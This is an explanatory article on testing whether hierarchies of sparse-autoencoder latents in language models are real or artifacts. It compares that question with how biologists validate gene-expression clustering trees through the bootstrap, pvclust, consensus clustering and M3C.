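# Testing whether feature hierarchies found in neural networks are stable or artifacts

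## What is a feature hierarchy in a neural network, and how could it be an artifact?

A feature hierarchy arranges the properties that a neural network represents, with general properties above more specific ones. For example, "bird" and "fish" might be placed under "animal". In mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal workings, researchers now extract thousands of such properties from a language model at a time, and a tree is a natural way to organize them. But the procedures for building trees will produce one from almost any data. A tree may therefore describe the network, or it may be an artifact, meaning that its shape comes from an accident of training, the text that the researchers happened to use, the method, or the statistics of language.

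### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, a token is represented by a list of numbers called its activation vector. The individual numbers, or neurons, are hard to interpret. In a small model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to represent, usually as a direction in the space of activations. When features outnumber dimensions, some directions have to overlap, so measuring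 one feature also picks up a little of the features whose directions overlap with its own.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that tries to undo this packing. It takes an activation vector $x$, turns it into a longer vector $a$ in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds $x$ from those few active entries. In the notation of Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, the two steps are

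$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the $W$ are matrices of learned weights and the $b$ are learned offsets. Training minimizes

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second sums the activations in $a$ to penalize using many units at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. A common variant, the Top-K SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $a$.

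Each entry of $a$ is a latent, a learned unit of the SAE and a candidate feature. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector, the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The latents together form the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer with only 512 neurons. Training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed.

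The loss contains no term for what the network does with $x$ afterwards. An SAE therefore finds directions that let it rebuild each activation from only a few of them, whether or not the network computes with those directions. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged this and stayed agnostic on whether features are the true parts of a model or "a convenient post-hoc description". The same uncertainty applies to a hierarchy of latents, which also introduces some of its own.

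Latents also serve as parts of larger explanations, such as circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of a network's components that researchers say carries out one behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of interacting attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between tokens) that identify the indirect object of a clause. More recent circuits have SAE latents as their nodes. Circuits can be compared and grouped like latents, and the same doubts apply to those groups.

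### How a dendrogram gets its branches

Agglomerative hierarchical clustering is the standard tool for turning a list of items into a tree. It starts with each item in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. A dendrogram is a drawing of these merges, and the height of each join shows how far apart the two groups were.

Take five latents that respond to "north", "south", "western", "cowboy" and "horse". A usual distance between two decoder vectors is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so that parallel vectors are at distance 0 and perpendicular ones at 1. Suppose the distances are these (the numbers are invented):

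| | south | western | cowboy | horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| north | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| south | | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| western | | | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| cowboy | | | | 0.30 |

"North" and "south" merge first, at height 0.20, then "cowboy" and "horse" at 0.30. Where "western" goes depends on the linkage, the rule for measuring the distance between groups. Single linkage uses the closest pair of members, which puts "western" 0.40 from the cowboy group and 0.50 from the compass group, so it merges with the cowboy group. Complete linkage uses the farthest pair, so the distances become 0.80 and 0.55, and "western" merges with the compass group instead. Average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs, 0.60 and 0.525, and also puts "western" in the compass group. (Ward's method, also common, merges whichever pair of groups adds least to the variance within groups.) Changing the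 linkage therefore moves one of the five latents to a different branch of the tree, even though the vectors are the same.

Cutting a dendrogram at a chosen height separates it into groups, each made up of the items that merged below the cut. With complete linkage, a cut at 0.60 gives two groups and a cut at 0.40 gives three, one of which contains only "western". With single linkage, a cut at 0.60 leaves everything in one group, because the last merge is at 0.50.

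Agglomerative clustering always runs to the end, so it always yields a tree. In *Revisiting Agglomerative Clustering*, Tokuda, Comin and Costa (2020) drew dendrograms from points scattered uniformly at random inside a circle, and every linkage rule they tried produced branches. When they applied a criterion for picking out clusters, many of the rules found two clusters in data that had one. Single linkage was the least prone to this error.

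### Ways to obtain a hierarchy of latents

The most direct route is to cluster the decoder vectors. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, an informal post signed "Team Steer", did this for SAEs on the language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, using cosine similarity. HDBSCAN, which is related to the procedure above, builds a tree from the density of the points, keeps the dense branches, and labels the rest as noise. Some of the clusters were very coherent. One had 17 latents for compass directions: four for north, four for south, three for east, five for west and one for northeast. Another had the days of the week plus a latent for "Yesterday". A third was about cooking, but this was hard to see from individual latents because the automatic descriptions of some mentioned only punctuation or numerical values.

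The clustering, though, classed most latents as noise, with over 90% in every layer of Gemma and about 65% in the best layer of GPT-2 Small. Team Steer had hoped to find a hierarchy with general concepts at the root and specific ones at the leaves, but the clusters support only the claim that some families of related latents exist. The team also tried k-means and ordinary agglomerative clustering, and called the results mixed. Maps of the clusters looked similar in neighbouring layers even though each layer has its own SAE. This is some evidence that the clusters aren't pure accident, but the team compared the maps only by eye.

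Safety researchers are interested in such families because they would like to monitor a model for dangerous concepts or steer it away from them. Team Steer suggested steering away from a whole family of latents at once. If the family's membership is an accident of one run, a monitor built on it has gaps that researchers cannot find by examining that run alone.

A second kind of clustering groups latents by when they are active, not by their decoder vectors. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) presents a dendrogram of its SAE latents as an "automated taxonomy". *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) builds a directed graph from co-activation and collects "feature families" by following the graph down from latents with no parent.

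The directed graph differs from a dendrogram in a way that is easy to miss. An inner node of a dendrogram is just a merge, and no latent need correspond to it. In a parent-child graph the parent is itself a latent. The usual criterion for such pairs is activation coverage, the share of a child's active inputs on which the parent is active too. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, write the condition as

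$$\frac{\#\{x : f_p(x) > 0 \text{ and } f_c(x) > 0\}}{\#\{x : f_c(x) > 0\}} > \tau,$$

where $f_p$ and $f_c$ are the activations of parent and child and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. If a "comma" latent is active on 200 tokens and a "punctuation" latent on 190 of them, the coverage is 0.95. If "punctuation" is active on 10,000 tokens overall, the coverage in the other direction is only 0.019, and this asymmetry is what tells parent from child.

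A third method compares dictionaries of different widths. In a wider dictionary, several narrower latents often replace one broad latent, which is called feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that is replaced by separate latents for question marks, periods and commas. To trace a split, researchers match each latent in the larger dictionary to the latent in the smaller one with the most similar decoder vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) counts a latent as novel when even its best match falls below a similarity threshold. *Gemma Scope* (2024) provides a series of SAEs that can be compared this way, with widths that double from about 16,400 latents to about 524,000. Feature absorption complicates the comparison because a parent latent stops activating on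 inputs where a more specific latent has taken over its role.

Finally, one can build the tree into the SAE. Cao and colleagues assign each latent below the top layer a parent during training and let the latent be active only when its parent is.

### Where a false tree can come from

One source of artifacts is the sample of text. Co-activation counts depend on the text researchers run through the model, and the SAE depends on the corpus used to train it. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) gives a simple example of how a sample can affect the result. Suppose an algorithm has to divide points drawn from four clusters, arranged roughly in a square, into two groups. Some samples will favour a horizontal split and others a vertical one. Both are reasonable, but a tree built from a single sample would show only one of them as its top branch.

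The random seed is another possible source of artifacts, because two SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings can learn different latents if they start from different weights. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual latents may be unstable across such runs while the subspaces they jointly occupy are reproducible. This suggests, but does not show, that groups of latents are more stable than their members.

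A hierarchy can also be an artifact of the method and its settings. The "western" latent above moved to a different group when the linkage rule changed, and real studies contain larger disagreements. In the chess network, clusters appeared in the latents' activation patterns but could not be found from their decoder vectors. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) searched for latents related to weddings in two ways, by similar decoder vectors and by similar effects on the model's output. The two searches found different sets, and the set based on effects had a more coherent theme.

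Activation coverage can also produce false parent-child links. Cao and colleagues describe a parent latent for times ("today", "morning") that had a child for "Republican" and "Democrat". Coverage was perfect because the time latent was very faintly active on the political tokens and the formula counts any activation above zero. They also found a latent with no discernible meaning, active on 20% of all tokens, that qualified as a parent of most of the interpretable latents that are active less often. Zhang and colleagues point out more generally that a hierarchy of nested activation sets reflects the geometry the SAE has learned, which need not match the meanings people would assign.

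The last source of artifacts is subtler, because even a good tree can mislead. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observed that words close together in WordNet, a dictionary organized as a tree of "is-a" relations, tend to occur near each other in text, and that this tendency falls off roughly exponentially with distance in the tree. Assuming that the tendency is positive and decreases with distance, they proved that the main axes of variation among the word vectors, apart from those that track only depth in the tree, separate broad branches first and finer ones later. For a small taxonomy of organisms, the second axis splits animals from plants, and the next two split birds from fish and flowers from trees.

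The proof concerns word2vec, a method that turns words into vectors from co-occurrence alone. The same pattern appears in the vectors Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens. So a language model can contain a neat tree of organisms without any mechanism for handling hierarchies. Nava and Wyart describe the geometry as robust, and their result doesn't rule out that the network also uses it, but finding a tree in the vectors is not enough to show that the network computes with one.

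### Stable, real and used

That step treats three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. A tree is stable if repeating the analysis with another seed, text sample or sensible method gives roughly the same branches. It is real if the branches reflect an organization the trained network has, so that the same analysis would not return them from a random network or from data without the structure. The network uses the tree if its behaviour depends on it, so that moving an input to a different branch changes the output to match. Shi and colleagues make similar distinctions with six levels, from a feature that some decoder can read to an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

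Stability is the easiest of these to check, since it takes only reruns, and it is tempting to read the other two into it.

A pattern can be stable and still be an artifact. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues reported that hierarchy appears as perpendicular vectors after the space is rescaled. For example, the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal". *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* ran the same code on five nonsense categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated objects, and found the same right angles. They also appeared when random numbers replaced the model's trained output vectors. Random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. In the 2,048 dimensions of the Gemma model, the cosine between two random directions typically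 differs from zero by only about 0.02. Repeating this test would therefore keep giving the same result without showing what the network learned in training.

A tree can also recur, and be real, with the network making little use of it. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, derived a vector for each parent concept in a hierarchy and scored it in two ways. Accuracy is how often the vectors pick out the right parent for a child, such as the group a given animal belongs to. Causality is how often an edit succeeds: subtract the vector for "part of France" from the model's state for "Paris", add the one for "part of Germany", and see whether the model now rates Germany as more likely than France. For the hierarchy of organisms the scores were:

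| Model | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The hierarchy can be read from all four models, about equally well in the last three, but the success of the edits drops by a factor of five from the first model to the last. Qwen3 14B would look much like the others if judged by accuracy alone.

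A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model might use the same information along a direction that the edit missed. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a cleaner case in image models that count objects, though it concerns a count rather than a tree. In the final layer, the count can be read accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations doesn't affect the prediction. In the middle layers, the same replacement changes the prediction, even though little of the count can be read there.

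## How do biologists test whether the branches of a gene-expression tree are real?

Biologists were building such trees long before anyone clustered the latents of a language model. In the late 1990s they began to use DNA microarrays, chips that measure the activity, or expression, of thousands of genes at once. Measuring several tissue samples gives a table with a row for each gene and a column for each sample. According to *New resampling method for evaluating stability of clusters* (Gana Dresen, Boes and colleagues, 2008), Eisen and colleagues introduced hierarchical clustering for these tables in 1998. It soon became the usual way to explore them. Researchers cluster the columns to find patients with similar tumours, or the rows to find genes that act together. They may propose that a branch in a tree of tumours is a subtype of a cancer, and doctors may then treat the patients in that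 branch differently.

Because clustering finds branches in any data, such a subtype may be an accident of the sample. Levine and Domany, in *Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity*, give the example of a scientist who measures the weight and shade of mice from one continuous population. The population's measurements form a figure eight, but her sample happens to have a gap at the narrow neck, so she finds two clusters and concludes that she has two types of mouse. Most other samples would have no gap there. Measuring more mice would show whether the gap is real, but researchers often have only one sample. They can imitate new samples by resampling the one they have, and most tests of gene-expression trees start from that idea.

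### The bootstrap for trees

The bootstrap is a general way to judge how much an estimate varies: repeat the analysis on datasets drawn with replacement from the original. It came to trees through phylogenetics, the study of how species descend from common ancestors. Felsenstein (1985), in *Confidence Limits on Phylogenies*, started from a table of species and characters. A character is a trait, such as the form of a tooth, or the letter at one position in a gene. With $n$ characters, his procedure runs as follows:

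1. Draw $n$ characters at random from the table, with replacement. Some come up twice or more and others not at all. Every species stays in the table.
2. Build a tree from the new table, using the same method as for the original.
3. Repeat this many times, to get a collection of bootstrap trees.
4. For each group of species, count the share of bootstrap trees in which exactly those species form a branch. This share is the branch support.

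If species A, B and C form a branch in 870 of 1,000 bootstrap trees, the branch has 87% support. A tree that joins A and B to D before C counts against the branch as much as a tree that separates all three. Large groups therefore tend to get lower support, because one misplaced member is enough for a tree to count against them.

The groups that appear in more than half of the bootstrap trees always fit together into a single tree. Any two of them must both appear in at least one of the bootstrap trees, so they cannot conflict. Biologists call the result a majority-rule consensus tree and label each branch with its support.

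Felsenstein proposed 95% as the threshold for statistical support. To see how much evidence that takes, suppose that no two characters conflict and that three of them mark a certain group. The group disappears from a bootstrap tree only if all $n$ draws miss all three, which happens with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{3}{n}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-3} \approx 0.05 .$$

So three characters are just enough. A single character would give about 63%.

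The bootstrap treats characters as independent, and Felsenstein regarded correlations between them as the most serious challenge to its use. By the same arithmetic, entering one trait three times under different names raises the support for its group from 63% to 95%, although the evidence has not changed. If 50 characters carry only as much information as 30 independent ones, the bootstrap trees vary too little and the support comes out too high. Felsenstein saw no way to know the equivalent number of independent characters in advance. The problem is worse with gene expression because genes under common control change their expression together, so a few hundred genes that separate two groups of tumours may be responding to the same few signals.

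He gave two further warnings. First, a tree has many branches, so a researcher who picks out the well-supported ones afterwards has run many tests, and some branches will pass by chance. Second, the bootstrap cannot correct a bad method. It shows how far the result could differ from the tree the same method would give with unlimited characters, but that tree may not be the true one. If the method is systematically wrong, support for a wrong branch rises as the data grow.

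*Robust and Efficient Confidence Limits for Phylogenomic Inference of Organismal Relationships* (Sharma and Kumar, 2025) reports that the standard bootstrap can give overconfident support to wrong branches when researchers combine hundreds or thousands of stretches of the genome into one table. Different stretches can have different histories, and some contain errors, but the bootstrap treats them all as draws from one pool.

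The threshold for strong support has also changed. *The structural history of Eukarya* sets it at 70%, using 10,000 replicates. Each replicate is made by deleting random entries from a table of distances between species, whereas Felsenstein's method redraws characters. A value of 70% therefore measures different things in the two methods, and a support value means little without a description of what was varied.

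### From species to tumours

Chakerian and Holmes (2010), in *Computational Tools for Evaluating Phylogenetic and Hierarchical Clustering Trees*, point out that phylogenetics and hierarchical clustering both produce binary trees with the items at the tips. The bootstrap used in phylogenetics can therefore be applied to gene-expression trees, with tissue samples in place of species and genes in place of characters. It tests whether the tree depends on the particular genes in the table, not whether another hundred patients would fall into the same branches.

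Kerr and Churchill used a different method for trees of genes, as Chakerian and Holmes describe. They fitted a statistical model that splits each measurement into the effects of the gene, the dye and the chip, plus noise. From the fitted model they generated artificial tables with fresh noise and clustered each one. A gene's stability is the share of these runs in which it falls in the same cluster. This tests how robust the tree is to measurement error, assuming the model describes that error well.

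A real branch can have low support. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 36.8% of the original items, because the chance that $n$ draws all miss a given item is $(1-1/n)^n$, which approaches $1/e$. That is a lot of data to lose from a small table. Gana Dresen and colleagues tried the method on 20 patients with melanoma of the eye, using only eight measurements from the Y chromosome, which should separate men from women. The original tree had all six women in one cluster, along with four men whose readings were contaminated by signals from other genes. The bootstrap consensus tree left 12 of the 20 patients outside any cluster.

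They then gave each measurement a random positive weight, so that none dropped out, and this recovered the cluster of women. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from disturbing the data less. On another small dataset, seven measurements of 22 primates, the weights reproduced the original tree exactly, but any small enough change would do the same. There is no general rule for how much to change the data. According to von Luxburg, too large a change can destroy the structure the researcher is looking for, and too small a change makes every result look stable.

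### Two support values in pvclust

Biologists have also argued over whether 95% support means 95% confidence. According to *Weighted bootstrapping*, Hillis and Bull thought the support values were consistently too low. Efron, Halloran and Holmes (1996), in *Bootstrap confidence levels for phylogenetic trees*, replied that the method has no such general bias, but that a more elaborate bootstrap brings the values closer to the usual meaning of a confidence level. The value for a particular branch can be too high or too low, depending on the local geometry.

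pvclust, a widely used program for hierarchical clustering, puts a correction of this sort on every branch of a dendrogram. Suzuki, Terada and Shimodaira (2019), in *Hierarchical Clustering with P-Values via Multiscale Bootstrap Resampling*, define two main values. The bootstrap probability (BP) is the plain branch support. The approximately unbiased p-value (AU) is the corrected one. Both run from 0 to 1, and high values favour the cluster, which is the reverse of how most p-values work. If AU is above 0.95, the researcher can reject the hypothesis that the cluster doesn't exist, at the 5% level.

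The bias in BP comes from the curvature of a boundary in the space of possible gene tables. Each table is a point in this space, and clustering returns the branch in question only for tables inside a certain region. The bootstrap tables scatter around the observed table, and BP is the share of them inside the region. If the region's boundary is flat, this share depends only on the distance from the observed table to the boundary, and BP works as a p-value. If the boundary is curved, the share also depends on the curvature. When the region bulges outward, its boundary curves back on all sides, so more bootstrap tables land outside than with a flat boundary, and BP is too low. When the boundary curves the other way, BP is too high.

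One bootstrap run cannot separate distance from curvature, but runs of different sizes can. By default, pvclust draws samples of ten sizes, from 0.5 to 1.4 times the original number of genes. Smaller samples scatter more widely, so curvature affects them more. If $r$ is the relative size of the sample, $v$ the signed distance to the boundary, $c$ the curvature term and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, the program fits

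$$\mathrm{BP}_r = \Phi\!\left(-v\sqrt{r} - \frac{c}{\sqrt{r}}\right)$$

to the ten results. The two values are then

$$\mathrm{BP} = \Phi(-v-c), \qquad \mathrm{AU} = \Phi(-v+c).$$

With a flat boundary, $c$ is zero and they agree.

BP and AU can also be far apart. The developers' guide, *An R package for hierarchical clustering with p-values*, analyses 916 genes in 73 samples of lung tissue, most of them tumours. For one cluster the fit gives $v = 0.667$ and $c = 1.172$, so BP is 0.033 and AU is 0.693. The cluster is almost certainly spurious judged by BP, but only unproven judged by AU. The AU value isn't reliable either, because the curve fits poorly for this cluster (the program's own check gives a p-value of 0.043).

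The correction also needs a lot of computing. With 1,000 replicates, another cluster in the lung data had an AU of 0.795 and a standard error of 0.733, which makes the estimate practically useless because AU lies between 0 and 1. With 10,000 replicates, its AU rose above 0.999. Cutting the standard error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many replicates.

Suzuki and colleagues state that AU is valid for clusters that the researcher had in mind before looking at the data. In exploratory work, people nearly always find the cluster in the tree and then look up its value. AU does not correct for this selection, but the program's third value, SI (for selective inference), does. None of the three values accounts for correlation between genes, because the program resamples the rows of the table as if they were independent observations.

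### Consensus clustering

*Consensus Clustering* (Monti, Tamayo and colleagues, 2003) counts how often each pair of items is grouped together across many runs, whereas branch support counts how often a whole group reappears. Monti and colleagues distrusted single trees, which "can lock in accidental features" of the merging rule, and wanted a summary that would work with any clustering algorithm.

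The researcher first chooses a number of clusters, $K$. Each run draws 80% of the tissue samples without replacement, clusters them into $K$ groups, and records which pairs of samples fell in the same group. For hierarchical clustering, Monti and colleagues used 500 runs for each $K$. They avoided drawing with replacement because it duplicates samples, and several copies of one tumour would look like a tight cluster.

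The results go into a consensus matrix. Let $M^{(h)}(i,j)$ be 1 if samples $i$ and $j$ share a cluster in run $h$ and 0 otherwise, and let $I^{(h)}(i,j)$ be 1 if run $h$ includes both of them. The entry for the pair is

$$M(i,j) = \frac{\sum_h M^{(h)}(i,j)}{\sum_h I^{(h)}(i,j)},$$

the number of times the two were grouped together divided by the number of times they were sampled together. With 80% sampling, a pair is in the same draw about $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of the time. If two tumours are sampled together 64 times in 100 runs and grouped together 48 times, their entry is $48/64 = 0.75$. Dividing by all 100 runs would give 0.48, as though the clustering were undecided about them.

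If the clusters are perfectly stable, every entry in the consensus matrix is 0 or 1. Researchers usually show the matrix as a heat map with the samples sorted, so that stable clusters appear as solid blocks along the diagonal. They can also use one minus the consensus as a distance and build a dendrogram that reflects many runs, rather than just one as an ordinary dendrogram does.

Monti and colleagues compared the matrices for different $K$ and looked for the cleanest. The method found four clusters in 103 tumours from four tissues. It found seven in normal tissue of 13 types, most of which had only a handful of samples. In a set of 248 leukaemia samples with six known subtypes, a single outlier formed its own cluster at $K=6$, which left only five clusters for the six subtypes. At $K=7$, six of the clusters matched the subtypes almost perfectly. These tests were easier than real discovery,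 though, because the team had first restricted each dataset to genes that mark the known classes.

They also tested consensus clustering on two simulated datasets without any clusters, each with 60 samples and 600 features. In both cases they correctly concluded that there was only one cluster, which suggested that the method would not find divisions where none existed.

### Stable clusters in data that have none

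The method spread through cancer genomics, and many studies offered the heat map as the main evidence for their subtypes. In 2014 Şenbabaoğlu, Michailidis and Li tested it on harder examples of data without clusters. They placed about 300 artificial samples on an evenly spaced grid inside a circle, added a little noise, and spread the result over 1,000 artificial genes. They ran consensus clustering 250 times for each $K$, drawing 80% of the samples each time. The base algorithm, k-means, places $K$ centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

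The circle has no groups, yet the heat maps showed clear blocks for two, three and four clusters, and the blocks became even more stable at seven or eight. With 100 samples in a square grid, four clusters came out best, apparently because the corners fixed their positions. The clusters were stable because k-means kept grouping the same samples together, but they were arbitrary because it was dividing a continuous cloud.

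Şenbabaoğlu and colleagues ran a more realistic test on glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) had used consensus clustering to divide 202 of these tumours into four subtypes. The consensus heat map had four crisp blocks, but the blocks were much weaker in the plain correlations between tumours, and a plot of the main axes of variation had no gaps between the subtypes. Şenbabaoğlu and colleagues then generated 50 artificial datasets that kept the correlations between the 1,740 genes but came from a single bell-shaped distribution. In a typical artificial dataset, consensus clustering found four blocks as crisp as those of the real tumours.

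So the heat map was not evidence for the subtypes, though they could still be real. Two other measures did find more structure in the tumours than in the artificial data. The usual check, which was to pick the genes that best separated the clusters and look for the same pattern in a second set of patients, wasn't much help either. When the three did this with 551 genes from one artificial dataset, the four-block pattern appeared again in all nine other artificial datasets they tried.

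Monti and colleagues had not run into the problem, probably because the 600 features in their unclustered data were independent. The cloud of data points was therefore about equally wide in every direction and had no natural place to cut. When genes vary together, the cloud is longer in a few directions. Cutting across the longest direction is then the best way to make two groups, and k-means finds nearly the same cut in every subsample. The choice of base algorithm may also matter, because the earlier tests used hierarchical clustering and self-organizing maps, not k-means.

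The 2014 critique also proposed a better summary of the consensus matrix, the proportion of ambiguous clustering (PAC). This is the share of pairs whose consensus value is neither close to 0 nor close to 1. If $\mathrm{CDF}_K(x)$ is the share of pairs with a value of at most $x$, then with the usual bounds

$$\mathrm{PAC}_K = \mathrm{CDF}_K(0.9) - \mathrm{CDF}_K(0.1).$$

Six samples form 15 pairs. If three of those pairs have values such as 0.3 or 0.75 and the rest are near 0 or 1, PAC is $3/15 = 0.2$. The researcher picks the $K$ with the lowest PAC. On simulated data with two to six real clusters, choosing $K$ this way found the right number of clusters more often than the six methods the critique compared it with.

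PAC alone still cannot show whether a dataset has any clusters. John, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *M3C*, computed it for a simulated dataset with a single cluster, using values of $K$ from 2 to 10. PAC fell steadily as $K$ increased, so ten clusters looked best only because ten was the largest number they tried. A related method, consensus clustering with nonnegative matrix factorization, had the opposite bias and favored two clusters. Neither method compares its score with what unclustered data would give.

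### A test against a single cluster

M3C (Monte Carlo reference-based consensus clustering) adds this comparison. It needs a null model, which is data that lacks the structure being tested but keeps the correlations between the real genes. John and colleagues construct this model as follows.

First they find the principal components of the real table, the perpendicular directions along which the samples vary most. Each sample has a score on each component. For each component, they replace the real scores with random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same standard deviation. They then convert the random scores back into gene values. The resulting artificial table has nearly the same correlations between genes as the real one, but its samples form a single cluster.

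They produce 100 such tables and run the whole of consensus clustering on each, for every $K$. The relative cluster stability index compares the average PAC of these reference tables with the real one:

$$\mathrm{RCSI}_K = \log_{10}\!\big(\text{mean reference } \mathrm{PAC}_K\big) - \log_{10}\!\big(\text{real } \mathrm{PAC}_K\big).$$

If the reference tables average 0.40 and the real data have 0.10, the index is $\log_{10} 4 \approx 0.60$. A positive value means the real clusters are more stable than those in the reference tables for the same $K$. Comparing at the same $K$ removes the advantage that a large $K$ has in any data.

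The index does not allow for how much PAC varies among the reference tables, so John and colleagues also compute a p-value. If $o_K$ of the $B$ reference tables have a PAC at least as low as the real one, then

$$p_K = \frac{o_K + 1}{B + 1}.$$

Biologists using M3C test the hypothesis that the data come from a single Gaussian (bell-shaped) cluster. They reject it if $p_K$ is below 0.05 for at least one $K$. Otherwise, they conclude there is no significant evidence of clusters. With 100 tables, $p_K$ cannot go below $1/101$, or about 0.0099. To get smaller values, M3C fits a smooth curve, a beta distribution, to the reference scores and calculates the p-value from the curve's tail.

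They applied this to seven published datasets, most of them from TCGA:

| Data | Groups published | Groups by M3C | p-value for that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma | 4 | 4 | 0.00059 |
| Ovarian cancer | 4 | 5 | 0.0078 |
| Lung cancer | 4 | 2 | 0.0018 |
| Diffuse glioma | 4 | 8 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Pheochromocytoma (an adrenal tumour) | 4 | 6 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Breast cancer (microRNA) | 7 | 1 | lowest was 0.27 |
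| Lupus | 7 | 1 | lowest was 0.15 |

The seven lupus subtypes came from cutting a dendrogram, the same operation that turns a tree of latents into families. John and colleagues suggest that the patients lie along a noisy spectrum rather than in separate groups. The evidence did support the four glioblastoma subtypes. Their heat map looked no better than one from unclustered data, but a formal comparison of the scores showed a difference between the two.

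The comparison with reference data also changed the choice of $K$ considerably. By PAC alone, the best $K$ was ten for glioblastoma, diffuse glioma and pheochromocytoma, and two for ovarian cancer. Of the five datasets with significant structure, only lung cancer had the same best $K$ with and without the comparison.

The p-values deserve some caution. All five significant ones are below 0.0099, so they depend on the fitted curve and not on direct counts. M3C also tests many values of $K$, and each additional test raises the chance of a false positive. A crude correction is to multiply each p-value by nine, the number of values from 2 to 10. Four of the five results would still be significant, but the p-value for ovarian cancer would rise to 0.07. Ovarian cancer is also the only dataset in which the published grouping did better than M3C's on a separate measure of cluster compactness.

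Rejecting the hypothesis of one Gaussian cluster does not prove that there are distinct types, because a single cloud of points with a bend or a long tail is also non-Gaussian. John and colleagues note that the test does not formally compare one number of clusters with another, and for lung cancer both two clusters ($p = 0.0018$) and four ($p = 0.0032$) were significant. They add that a low p-value does not guarantee that the clusters will reappear in new patients.

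On simulated data with real clusters, the index gave the right number about 10% more often than the p-value did. On data with no clusters, the index did not separate real structure from false, and only the p-value gave the right answer. A researcher therefore needs the p-value to decide whether there are any clusters and can then use the index to help choose how many.

None of this tests a hierarchy, because a consensus matrix for six clusters looks the same whether they are six equally related groups or three closely related pairs. M3C therefore also takes the most central member of each cluster, builds a dendrogram of these members, and applies the SigClust test to pairs of clusters to check whether the two could be parts of one Gaussian cloud. Every split in the dendrogram was significant for the six pheochromocytoma clusters, and none was in unclustered data. This comes closer to a test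 of branches, but SigClust only checks whether two groups are distinct, not whether they belong next to each other in the tree.

### When stability reflects the algorithm

The results on the circle and the square raise a more general doubt about what stability measures. von Luxburg reviews the mathematics, most of which concerns k-means. The instability of an algorithm is the expected disagreement between its results on two independent samples,

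$$\mathrm{Instab}(K,n) = \mathbb{E}\,\big[d\big(\mathcal{C}_K(S_n),\, \mathcal{C}_K(S'_n)\big)\big],$$

where $S_n$ and $S'_n$ are samples of $n$ points, $\mathcal{C}_K$ is the division into $K$ clusters, and $d$ is the share of points on which two divisions disagree after the best possible matching of their labels.

An idealized k-means always finds the best division, the one with the smallest total squared distance from the points to their cluster centres. Its instability goes to zero as the samples grow if the underlying population has a single best division into $K$ clusters, but not if several divisions are equally good. This holds whether or not $K$ is the right number of clusters.

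For instance, suppose there are three clusters, and two of them are closer to each other than to the third. With $K=2$, idealized k-means merges the close pair every time, so the result is stable even though the number of clusters is wrong. If the three were equally far apart, merging any pair would work equally well, and the result would change from sample to sample. Real data are rarely so symmetric, so with enough data idealized k-means is stable for almost every $K$, and stability doesn't show which $K$ is right.

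Fortunately, k-means in practice starts from random centres and often stops at a division that no small step can improve, even though a better one exists. If it is run with $K = 3$ on two well-separated clusters, and the starting centres cover both, one cluster gets two centres and is split. About half of the runs split one cluster and half split the other, and this disagreement shows that three is too many. When $K$ is too small, the results can be stable or unstable, depending on details such as the relative sizes of the clusters.

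Strong instability is a good reason to reject a grouping, but stability is a much weaker reason to accept one, because an algorithm biased toward a particular grouping will keep producing it whether or not it matches anything in the data. Von Luxburg, writing about k-means, and Felsenstein, writing about evolutionary trees, agree on this.

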